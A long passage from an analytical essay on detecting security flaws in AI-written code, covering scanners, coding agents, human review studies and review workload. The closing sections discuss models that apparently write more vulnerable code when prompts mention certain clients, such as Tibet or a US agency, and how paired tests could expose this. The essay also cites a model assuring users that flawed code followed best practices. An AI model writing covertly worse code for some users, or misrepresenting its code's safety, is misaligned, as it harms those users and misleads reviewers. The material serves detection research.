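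Invicti may also have been handicapped by scanning without logging in. Every application came with a test account for each role, but Chaddha and Cao don't say whether Invicti used them. Without an account, it could hardly have found a flaw that only a branch manager can exploit. Its ten correct reports were all informational findings, such as missing security headers and outdated JavaScript libraries.

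The benchmark also provides less evidence about missing logins than the totals suggest. The prompts required logins and the AI tools supplied them, so most of the serious flaws concern what users can do after logging in. For example, the bank app checked that whoever froze an account was a branch manager, but not that the account belonged to the manager's branch. A scanner that misses this flaw might still detect an admin page that is open to everyone, as in the site that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for CrowdStrike.

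Dynamic testing generally can't reveal how an application stores passwords, but it could in the insurance system. The system used a database library that returned every field of a user's record unless the code named the fields it wanted. The code didn't, so responses that included user data also included password hashes. The system hashed passwords with SHA-256, which is too fast for that purpose, and used the same fixed salt for every user. Snyk had access to that code, but none of its five reports, as Chaddha and Cao describe them, was about the hashing. Some were about hard-coded passwords that turned out to be demonstration data.

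Testing the running application can expose false alarms that come from reading the code. Claude Code reported that the bank's customers could make themselves administrators because the profile update function copied every submitted field into the user's record. But a definition in another file limited those fields to five harmless ones, such as the name and phone number. Neo ruled out the vulnerability by sending a single request to change both the first name and the role, and only the first name changed.

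### Comparing what different users can reach

If a scanner can't tell which pages should be private, developers could give it a list of what each user may do. Dharmaadi and colleagues say that ZAP and Burp Suite (another popular scanner) need a person to write such a list before they can test access control. Their tool, BACFuzz, infers the rules by comparing what an application offers to different users, but it works only on PHP applications.

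The tester provides an account for each role, such as customer, manager and administrator. BACFuzz explores the site from each account, and once without logging in, and records the requests the browser sends. If only the administrator's pages produce a request to create a staff account, BACFuzz resends that request as a customer. For requests that several roles can make, it uses the same account but asks for a different record, for example by replacing one customer's number with another's. A language model picks out the fields that are likely to refer to protected records.

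BACFuzz checks whether such an attempt succeeded by monitoring the commands that the application sends to its database, rather than relying on the response. If a value from the forbidden request appears in a command that changes data, the application has probably carried out the request. BACFuzz then repeats the attempt with other values to rule out a coincidence.

In tests on 20 applications, BACFuzz found 16 of 17 known flaws and 26 new ones. The known flaw it missed was in PrestaShop, an online-shop program that converts a module's name into a number before updating the database, so the value in the request never appeared in the database command. The 94% recall is probably optimistic, because Dharmaadi and colleagues had studied 15 of the 17 flaws to decide how the tool should work.

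They describe the rate of false alarms as low, but it depends heavily on application size. Their results list about 14 false alarms alongside the 26 new flaws, and all the false alarms were in large applications. In the six largest, each with more than 180,000 lines of code, only seven of about 21 new reports were correct. One cause was coincidental matches on short numbers, since a value such as 1 can appear in a database command for many reasons.

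BACFuzz detects only attempts that change data, which is a bigger limitation for the shop. It could detect a stranger creating a staff account, but not one reading the customer list, because reading doesn't change the database.

BACFuzz could miss flaws on a completely open page, even for actions it can detect elsewhere. Before it reports a flaw, it uses the less privileged account to open the page the request came from and checks for the button or link that triggers the request. If the button is there, BACFuzz treats the action as permitted. On a staff page without any login, a stranger would see the button too, so BACFuzz might wrongly treat the stranger's access as permitted. Comparing users works best when the application hides a function from some of them but fails to block it. If the application shows everything to everyone, the tester still needs a separate statement of what should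 be private.

### Checking the code for access flaws

Yang and colleagues analysed source code with FLINT, a tool that combines a language model with an ordinary program. For each function that handles a request, the model lists the records it touches and the checks that seem to protect them. The program then traces whether each check concerns the current user and the right record, and whether it comes before the record is used. Only checks that the program can verify count. In the access-token example, the program rejected the check the model had listed because none of the values in it came from the stored token.

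FLINT found 112 previously unknown flaws in 57 popular open-source applications. Yang and colleagues confirmed each one with a working attack on their own copy of the software. In 40 cases the code had no check, and in 41 it checked the wrong record. Nearly three-quarters of the flaws (82) let an attacker read data without changing it, so BACFuzz's method would have missed them.

To compare FLINT with other tools, Yang and colleagues collected 69 functions with a known access flaw, each in two versions, one from before the developers fixed the flaw and one from after. A useful tool should flag the first version and pass the second. The table gives averages over the 35 projects that the functions came from.

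| Tool | Flawed version flagged | Repaired version flagged | Only the flawed version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 17% | 16% | 1% |
| Language model shown the relevant code | 47% | 11% | 37% |
| FLINT | 85% | 27% | 63% |
| Codex CLI | 97% | 23% | 74% |
| Claude Code | 92% | 12% | 80% |

Semgrep's 17% is almost useless as a measure of detection, because Semgrep flagged the repaired versions almost as often. Its rules matched the kind of function rather than the flaw. CodeQL scored zero for the same reason as in Peng and colleagues' test. None of the queries that Yang and colleagues ran covers access to individual records, and CodeQL's query for that flaw supports only C#, which wasn't among the languages tested.

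The two best performers, Claude Code and Codex CLI, were coding agents, AI programs that can search a whole project for relevant files. They beat Yang and colleagues' own tool, FLINT. All three ran on the same DeepSeek model, so the agents' results may differ with the models that Anthropic and OpenAI supply. The agents did worse on 41 flaws that the researchers had discovered themselves, a set that may favour FLINT. Claude Code flagged 34 of the affected functions and Codex CLI flagged 40, but they located the flaw correctly in only 21 and 23. FLINT flagged 33 and located the flaw correctly in 28.

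Yang and colleagues also altered some of the repairs so that a check remained but the original attack worked again. Of 31 such functions, Codex CLI flagged 30, Claude Code 27 and FLINT 24, while the language model without an agent flagged 14. The agents' results are encouraging for catching checks that only look right.

These tests specified which function each tool should examine, but a company wouldn't have that information. When FLINT examined five whole applications, it reported a definite problem in 49% of 786 functions. Yang and colleagues read the 24 highest-confidence reports and judged eight to be real or plausible, seven to have little impact, and nine to be wrong. FLINT also assumes that the login works and excludes authentication flaws, so the results provide little evidence about whether it would catch a page with no login at all.

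### The 5,000 open applications

Applications with no login do reach the internet. In May 2026, several outlets reported that the Israeli security company Red Access had found about 5,000 of them, built with AI tools for people who can't program. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* quotes WIRED's report that more than 5,000 applications had "virtually no security or authentication of any kind". Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) instead describes the 5,000 as containing sensitive corporate data.

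The figures come from Red Access's report *The Shadow Builders*, which the company summarised in an article for The Hacker News (2026). Red Access found more than 380,000 publicly accessible web assets on the leading platforms. About 5,000 "looked corporate", and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data and lacked basic access controls. TechTarget also reports 5,000 applications built for corporate purposes, 40% of which exposed sensitive data.

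According to the WIRED report, some of them had a login but let visitors in after they signed up with any email address. These authenticated visitors without checking whether they were authorized.

Red Access sells a product for monitoring such applications, and the platforms disputed its findings. Lovable and Base44 told Axios that the company had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. Base44 added that the owners of two of the applications had made them public on purpose. Axios itself verified several exposed applications, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with a British supplier's unredacted customer-service conversations.

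The scan can't show how often AI models leave out a login. Many of the 380,000 assets may be ordinary public websites, and Red Access's summary doesn't explain how it decided which ones looked corporate. In some cases the code may not be at fault, since Axios reports that some of the platforms made new applications public unless the user changed a setting. A static scanner would find nothing wrong with the code of such an application, but a single request from outside would show that it was open.

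A company can make that request only if it knows the application's address. Red Access describes employees who built these applications and connected them to company systems without telling the IT department, so the usual checks before release never happened. Red Access's first recommendation is to ask employees what they have built.

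## Code review by people

Unlike a scanner, a colleague who reviews the staff page may know that the customer list is private. But experiments suggest that reviewers often don't think about security until somebody tells them to, and AI has given them much more code to read.

### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer normally reads a change, not the whole program. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. The author opens a pull request, which proposes changes to the codebase. One or more reviewers read the changed lines, comment on them, and accept the request, reject it or wait for another revision.

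The shop's staff page is new, so the reviewer sees every line, including the database password and the call to MD5. But no line shows that the login is missing. If another part of the site requires a login for this page, that code hasn't changed and so isn't in the pull request. The reviewer has to remember it or look it up.

Finding defects is only one purpose of review. Newman and colleagues also list improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team informed and sharing ownership. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned potential security flaws. This low share doesn't prove that reviewers neglect security, because most changes may contain no security flaw.

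### Known flaws, hired reviewers

In a 2013 experiment, Edmundson et al. hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Each was a case of SQL injection, cross-site scripting, or cross-site request forgery, in which another website tricks a user's browser into submitting a form. None of the developers found all seven.

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a Berkeley dissertation, reports that in a study of 30 hired reviewers, overall effectiveness was low and varied widely between reviewers. Neither experience nor education explained the differences, so a company can't solve the problem just by giving security reviews to its most senior people. The reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may be a greater readiness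 to report things.

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that Edmundson et al. concluded manual review could be impractical because it takes several people to find a vulnerability. Their reviewers had the advantage of knowing that the exercise was about security.

### What developers notice unprompted

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested what developers notice when nobody has mentioned security. They recruited 146 volunteers online, most with at least three years of professional experience, and asked them to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. 80 of them, chosen at random, received code with an SQL injection vulnerability. The other 66 received a version that used a number from the user without checking its range, so a negative number gave the user an unfair benefit.

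Both flaws come from a missing check on input, but SQL injection has a well-known pattern, while nothing about the unchecked number looks wrong. The unchecked number is therefore the better stand-in for a missing login check.

Fifty-two of the 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which 37 of those 66 found. Many of them were therefore reading with some care, but they were checking whether the code worked.

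Braz and colleagues then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection, and another seven found the unchecked number. Despite the warning, 45 of the 66 never found the vulnerability. In eight of their explanations, they said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for it.

### One instruction and two checklists

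Real reviewers get no warning that a flaw exists. An instruction to look for security problems is more realistic, and Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested it in 2022 in *Less Is More* (not the 2026 paper of that title about CodeQL). Their 150 volunteers reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code had two flaws: it hashed passwords with MD5, and it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred.

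One group received no special instructions. A second was told to review the code for security. The third and fourth groups were told the same and also got a checklist. One of these groups got a 22-item list based on OWASP's guide, and the other got a list of seven items that all applied to this change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found MD5 | Found the logged password |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 21% | 3% |
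| Look for security problems | 41 | 61% | 46% |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 57% | 46% |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 68% | 46% |

(The paper prints 61% in the last row for MD5, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

*Less Is More* describes instructed developers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found MD5 roughly tripled, which is still a large effect for one sentence of instruction.

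Neither checklist led to a significant improvement over the plain instruction, but the groups were too small to rule one out. For MD5, the difference between the short checklist and the plain instruction was seven percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. More surprisingly, nearly a third of the reviewers whose checklist covered MD5 still missed it.

The 21% figure is the most relevant to the shop because it concerns the same flaw in very similar code. MITRE rates manual source code review "High" for detecting weak hashing, which may be fair when the reviewer is looking for it. The 21% comes from only 33 reviewers who weren't, so the true rate for such reviewers could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. A simple rule that reports every use of MD5 would have caught the flaw every time.

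Reviewers who worked without instructions and missed MD5 most often blamed a lack of knowledge. Others had concentrated on different aspects of the code, and three thought finding such flaws wasn't their job. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." If the people running that assessment assume the reviewers have read the code, nobody looks for the flaw.

The only uninstructed reviewer to notice the logged password worked at a bank that regularly sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the effect of the instruction.

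Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021), in *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, found much the same with freelancers. They asked the freelancers to review short pieces of code that stored passwords, and prompted half of them to consider security. The freelancers said they felt responsible for security but didn't focus on it in their reviews, and almost half wanted to release the insecure code. The prompt significantly affected their awareness of security.

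### How many reviewers would it take?

If each reviewer independently has a 21% chance of noticing a flaw, two reviewers would catch it 38% of the time, and it would take ten to reach 90%. Three would be enough at the 61% rate that instructed reviewers achieved for MD5. Most companies can't assign ten reviewers, and assuming independence is optimistic because developers who have never learned that MD5 is unsafe will all miss it.

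None of these experiments planted a hard-coded secret or a missing login, so the detection rates for those flaws are unknown. A reviewer at the shop might do better than the volunteers in the Braz experiments, who didn't know the codebase, had no colleague to ask and had little at stake beyond a $5 donation to charity. The reviewer might also do worse, because each volunteer reviewed a single change of modest size that contained a flaw, while a reviewer at work may read many sound changes in a row before a flawed one arrives.

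### Twice as many changes per reviewer

The best evidence on workload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

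The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The requests also got longer, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61. The firm coped partly by having people review a smaller share of them:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
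| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because they are shares of a growing total. If they start from the same baseline as the 3.1 figure, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment also rose by about two-thirds, so people weren't reviewing less than before.

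About half of all pull requests received a human approval without comment, both before and after. Repository records don't show whether a reviewer read a change carefully, or at all, or understood it, so an approval without comment is only a rough sign that somebody merged code without understanding it.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are reassuring about code that visibly breaks, but they are weak evidence about flaws like the shop's, which don't disturb daily use. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects and incidents.

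This was one company that gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so most firms have probably seen smaller increases. Newman and colleagues provide broader but weaker evidence from a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. In separate interviews, developers with heavy review loads described fatigue and reviews that were shallow or skipped. The survey's response rate was 9%, and developers who find review a burden may have been more likely to respond.

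### Do people review the code that agents submit?

AI agents now open pull requests on GitHub. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of these from a public collection called AIDev. They found no recorded review for 61%. Most of the recorded reviews came from AI tools alone, and by the study's counts a person took part in reviewing only 16% of the pull requests.

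Much of that reflects which projects use agents. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, by the same counts, 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's had a human reviewer. But the reviewers wrote less on the agents' requests. Human review remarks, including brief ones like "thanks", averaged 0.43 per request from an agent and 0.74 per request from a person. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with 2% on people's code.

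A missing record doesn't prove that nobody read the code, either, because the developer who started the agent may have checked its work before merging it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that for 40% of agents' pull requests in its own GitHub sample, the only person who examined the code was the developer who started the agent. Agents' code gets either more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether that developer's check counts as independent.

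Human review became more common in the open-source sample while it declined at the company, so growing use of AI doesn't inevitably mean less review. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human code. Open-source maintainers often deal with strangers and have no productivity target to meet, which may explain the difference.

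### Do reviewers trust AI-written code too much?

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 65% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones. If some uncertainty remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written request, compared with 19% for a human one. These are questionnaire answers, though, and the example of the freelancers who felt responsible for security is a reason for caution about relying on such answers.

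In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people in the AIDev collection who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second. Comments on specific lines were about a fifth less frequent in the latest tenth of reviews than in the earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same months, so these reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

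Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which a reviewer who has approved many sound changes from an agent starts to approve them by reflex. But the agents also received updates during the period, and if their code improved, a sensible reviewer would approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't settle the question. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found rising approval but not the predicted shift towards lower-effort comments. The absence of that shift weakens the case for habituation.

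The company's records don't suggest that reviewers are more lenient towards AI-written code either. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, Singh et al. showed proposed code revisions to 385 developers and varied whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no detectable effect on which revisions the developers accepted, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. An older study with 37 students found slightly lower acceptance for code labelled as machine-written, but it involved an automated repair tool from before modern language models.

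Complexity may therefore be a bigger danger than the AI label. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written pull request was 66 lines long after the target was set, compared with 41 for the rest. Longer changes aren't necessarily more complex, but they give a reviewer more to keep in mind.

Many developers worry more specifically that AI-written code looks so clean that reviewers relax. Agarwal and colleagues collected this view from blogs and Reddit threads, where one writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard" and another said that login code "looks correct" to anyone who isn't thinking like an attacker. The mechanism is plausible, and they include it in their theory of how AI changes review, but they present it as a claim for others to test.

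Singh et al. varied the code's label and complexity, but not its polish or the confidence of an accompanying explanation. So there is no good estimate of how much harm would come from a statement like DeepSeek-R1's that its flawed payment code followed "PayPal's best practices". The results on instructions give some reason for concern, because if one sentence can make reviewers think about security, a sentence assuring them that somebody has taken care of it might have the opposite effect.

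### What people know that tools don't

There is evidence that code reviewers find a wide range of security flaws. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and PHP, and found that reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of weakness. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects. The experiments don't show that everyday review is as effective as OWASP's *CRV2 Introduction* claims. That text, part of an archived guide to code review, calls the practice "probably the single-most effective technique" for finding security flaws early.

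Both studies count only what reviewers caught or discussed, so neither shows how much they missed. OpenSSL's reviewers are also presumably more alert to security than most. Results for whole projects are mixed. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects that concluded that review reduces security bugs. They also cite a study of Chromium that contradicted earlier findings that having more reviews and reviewers helps.

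The argument for human review is strongest for the missing login, because the static tools in Peng and colleagues' test caught no missing access checks. The reviewer at the shop knows what a customer list is and who works there. Reviewers noticed the unchecked number about one time in five. If they notice a missing login only that often, they will still catch some that the tools would miss. The comparison is rough because the flaws and the code differ.

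AI may be pushing reviewers towards this kind of question. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem. A reviewer who asks what the staff page is for is more likely to ask who should be able to open it, but probably less likely to notice MD5 on line 140. That would be a reasonable trade if a scanner reliably caught the MD5, but not if the reviewer thinks about intent without considering security.

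The experiments suggest a simple way to make that more likely, which is to ask reviewers to look for security problems. In *Less Is More*, this instruction raised detection of both flaws by about 40 percentage points, even without a checklist. Nobody has measured whether the effect lasts. The volunteers read the instruction once, just before a single review. A developer who sees the same sentence on every pull request may stop reading it within weeks, particularly with twice as many pull requests to review.

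## Code that is worse only for some prompts

Scanners and reviewers judge one program at a time. If a model writes worse code only under some prompts, they might catch an individual flaw without anyone noticing that some customers get worse code than others. A tool can therefore be good at finding flaws but useless for detecting this pattern.

Whether a check catches a flaw depends on the kind of flaw, not its cause, so detection rates from ordinary code also apply to code that is worse only for some prompts, as long as each kind of flaw is considered separately. In the test by Peng and colleagues, the detection rate for missing access checks was zero.

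Noticing unequal treatment requires comparing programs that the model wrote for different people, and no conventional check does that. Even a reviewer who knows who the customer is sees only the version written for that customer. This matters for security because conventional checks miss many flaws, so some of the extra flaws in the worse code remain in the released product. If the checks caught every flaw, worse code would mean little more than extra repairs.

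### What the scanner leaves behind

Suppose CrowdStrike's rates are right, and DeepSeek-R1 writes vulnerable programs 19% of the time under a neutral prompt and 27.2% of the time when the prompt says the program is for a control system in Tibet. Suppose also that each vulnerable program has one flaw, and that the company's scanner finds 34% of flaws, as CodeQL did in GPT-4o's code. The table shows the expected results for 100 programs written under each prompt.

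| Per 100 programs | Neutral prompt | Tibet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable before the scan | 19 | 27.2 |
| Reported, if recall is 34% for all flaws | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| Missed, if recall is 34% for all flaws | 12.5 | 18 |
| Reported, if the scanner misses all the extra flaws | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Missed, if the scanner misses all the extra flaws | 12.5 | 20.7 |

If the scan has equal recall for both customers, both end up with fewer vulnerable programs, and the gap between them shrinks from 8.2 to about 5.4 percentage points. But the Tibetan customer still has 43% more vulnerable programs than the neutral one, the same as before the scan.

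If the extra flaws are of a kind the scanner can't detect, such as missing login checks, the relative gap grows from 43% to 65%. The scanner also flags the same number of programs for both customers, so even sorting the scan reports by customer would show no difference.

If instead all the extra flaws were calls to MD5 and the scanner had a reliable rule for them, the company could fix every one, and both customers would be left with 12.5 vulnerable programs. CrowdStrike doesn't break down its results by kind of flaw, so it isn't clear which case is closest to the truth.

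### The same task under two prompts

A paired test can reveal the pattern. The tester gives the model the same tasks with and without an irrelevant detail. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced each program then scores them. For the staff page, one prompt might say the code is for a shop, and the other might say it is for a shop in Tibet.

Everything else has to stay the same, because wording alone can affect security. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that open models wrote vulnerable code more often when a prompt's opening clause was edited or words late in a sentence were removed. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found more vulnerabilities as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* showed that changing even one character can affect security.

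A good test therefore also includes harmless details of similar length in the same position, such as "for a local restaurant". If mentioning a restaurant raises the vulnerability rate as much as mentioning Tibet does, the politics of Tibet are probably not the cause.

Hiding the prompt isn't enough to make scoring blind, because the answer can contain clues to what the prompt said. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told two models the nationality, gender and experience of the developer they were helping. About 65% of the responses from one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained a culturally specific greeting such as "Namaste", and about a third contained a longer passage in the developer's presumed native language. Before anyone scored the code, the tester would have to remove such clues, including any in its comments and names.

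### How many programs it takes

The number of programs needed depends on the two vulnerability rates, p₁ and p₂, and on how much risk of error the tester accepts. The usual choices are a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). These give the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of outputs per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

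For 19% and 27.2%:

n = 7.84 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.082² ≈ 410

The test therefore needs about 820 programs in total. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple that number, because the gap is squared in the denominator. CrowdStrike had 250 outputs for each version of the prompt.

The figure of 410 applies when the outputs are unrelated, the tester tries only one detail, and the judge is always right. The next table drops these assumptions one at a time.

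| Situation | Outputs needed per group |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 410 |
| A judge that is wrong about 9% of programs | 700 |
| 120 candidate details | 1,000 |
| Five runs of each task, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers | 1,230 |
| CodeQL as the judge | 5,700 |

Repeating a task adds less information than running a new one. Running one task 410 times would measure the detail's effect on that task very precisely, but not its effect on any other task. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same task. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the required sample size triples.

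That penalty comes from giving each group different tasks. A paired test gives both groups the same tasks, which avoids much of the penalty, and sometimes all, because a hard task is equally hard for both. The rest comes from details that affect some tasks more than others, and only adding more tasks can reduce it.

Gupta and colleagues tested correctness, not security, but their results show how pairing works. They gave Gemini 1,055 programming puzzles. When the prompt described the developer as a junior, non-binary person from India, Gemini failed 78 puzzles that it had solved under the neutral prompt, and solved 40 that it had failed. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these 118 puzzles, whose outcomes differed between the two prompts. If the description made no difference, they should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split as uneven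 as 78 to 40 less than once in a thousand tries.

They tried 18 such descriptions, however, and calculated that 18 tests at the 5% level have about a 60% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Of Gemini's 18 results, only the one for the Indian junior developer remained significant after a strict correction for this. With 120 candidate details, as in CrowdStrike's experiment, the same correction raises the required sample from 410 to about 1,000 per group. Testing needs fewer outputs if a small first round is used to pick out suspicious details and only those are tested again on fresh outputs. If only one detail is left for the second round, 410 per group is enough.

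If the judge misclassifies 9% of sound programs and 9% of vulnerable ones, it will measure vulnerability rates of 19% and 27.2% as 24.6% and 31.3%, and the smaller gap is harder to detect. A scanner makes a much worse judge. CodeQL had a recall of 34% and flagged about 11% of the sound samples in Firouzi and Ghafari's test. With those error rates, it would flag about 15% of the programs in one group and 17% in the other, and the tester would need about 5,700 outputs per group to distinguish them.

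The attempt by gersonkroiz to reproduce CrowdStrike's result had several of these problems. One version ran 20 tasks five times each. With the resulting 100 outputs per prompt, the chance of detecting a gap of CrowdStrike's size is only a little over one in four. Another version used static analysis to score 282 samples. If that analysis made errors at CodeQL's rates, the chance was about one in ten, even with 282 samples per prompt. In one version, the judge rated 85% of the code written under the neutral prompt as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate.

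### What one customer can see

The Tibetan customer in the example sees scan reports on about nine programs in every 100. The customer can't tell from those reports that the number would have been six or seven under a neutral prompt. If the standing instructions for its coding assistant include its name and location, every request the customer has sent contains the trigger.

Published failure rates aren't a reliable baseline, because they come from other tasks and judges. The customer's own past results aren't reliable either, because its projects and the models change.

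The customer could run a paired test by removing the detail from some requests, but it would first have to suspect that detail and then repeat the test many times. Companies often test a model before they adopt it, but according to Booz Allen, most of them run each version of a prompt only once. If 19% of the programs from one prompt and 27.2% from the other are flawed, a single program from each would be sound in both cases 59% of the time.

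### Tests of other models

The most careful paired test so far found no effect. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) gave seven models nine Python tasks, each aimed at one weakness, and varied the industry the code was for. The eight industries included healthcare, banking and nuclear power. One model returned no code. The table shows how often two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, flagged code from the other six.

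| Prompt | Share of programs flagged |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 14.0% |
| Same task, with the industry's vocabulary | 13.2% |
| Full description of the industry and its system | 11.4% |
| Full description of an online shop or online school | 10.5% |

None of the differences from the neutral prompt was statistically significant overall, and no industry stood out. The shop and the school, which were non-critical controls, had nearly the same rate as the eight critical industries, so the small drop probably had nothing to do with how critical the industry was.

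The full descriptions also changed some of the tasks. For path traversal, the neutral prompt asked for a function with two inputs, while the industry versions fixed the folder and left only one. The share of flagged programs fell from 16% to 1.4%, perhaps entirely because the task was easier. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran acknowledge the problem and treat the vocabulary-only prompts as the cleaner comparison. With those prompts, the share flagged differed by 0.8 points, and the simple margin of error rules out an average rise of more than about four points.

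For a single industry, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more, so it could have missed one as large as CrowdStrike's 8.2-point gap. The scanners also limited the test because they flagged programs for only three of the nine tasks. For one of those tasks, which involved loading saved data unsafely, they flagged every program under the neutral prompt, so the rate could not rise under other prompts.

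Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran then read the 90 programs from the six tasks where neither scanner had reported anything, and found that 24 were vulnerable. These included 14 of the 15 programs written for the cross-site scripting task and seven of the 15 written for the weak cryptography task. The missed flaws were no more common under the full industry prompts (6 of 32) than under the neutral one (8 of 29), but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

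*SecDrift* is therefore decent evidence that ordinary business details don't have a large effect on the flaws that scanners recognise. It doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's finding, because none of the industries it covers is politically sensitive. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the six models, but it returned code for only 43% of the prompts.

Gupta and colleagues also found no security pattern across their 18 descriptions, but their test had little chance of finding one. Programming puzzles rarely involve passwords, databases or logins, and Bandit reported only 40 issues in about 20,000 programs by Gemini. It reported 916 issues in 16,117 programs by the other model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, nearly all of low severity. Of those 916, the neutral prompt produced 48 and each description produced between 34 and 71. With so many comparisons, that spread could easily be chance.

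Their GPT-OSS results also show how missing answers can distort a paired test. The model seemed to solve more puzzles under all 18 descriptions than under the neutral prompt, by an average of 4.5 percentage points, or about 48 puzzles. But the neutral prompt had 275 missing answers, mostly because the model ran out of space while reasoning, compared with an average of about 203 per description. The published percentages are consistent with counting missing answers as failures, so the difference of 72 missing answers could account for the whole improvement.

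Refusals cause the same difficulty in security tests, and they were common in the study that did report an effect. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its technical appendix lists eight tasks, most of them requests to write or change code, and 27 versions of the system prompt. The tasks stayed the same while the client varied, and four of the clients were harmless, including the local restaurant. When the client was a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 5% for MiniMax M2.5. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude.

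The appendix counts 3,389 test runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That averages fewer than eight for each combination of the five models and 27 prompts, although the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times. The chart of the results shows no margins of error. It also compares results for the federal agency with results for no client, when the restaurant would have been a better control.

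An effect as large as Qwen3-Coder's could still be real. If 19% of programs were vulnerable under the neutral prompt, detecting a 130% increase would take only about 50 outputs per group, but detecting a 20% increase would take about 1,800. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the score isn't a simple percentage of vulnerable programs. Booz Allen's headline claim that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code therefore rests on one large effect and two that could easily be noise. Claude's apparent improvement could easily be noise too.

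CrowdStrike may already have data that would help. It added phrases to the prompt that included "for a government organization" and "based in the USA", which together describe nearly the same client, but it published no rate for that combination.

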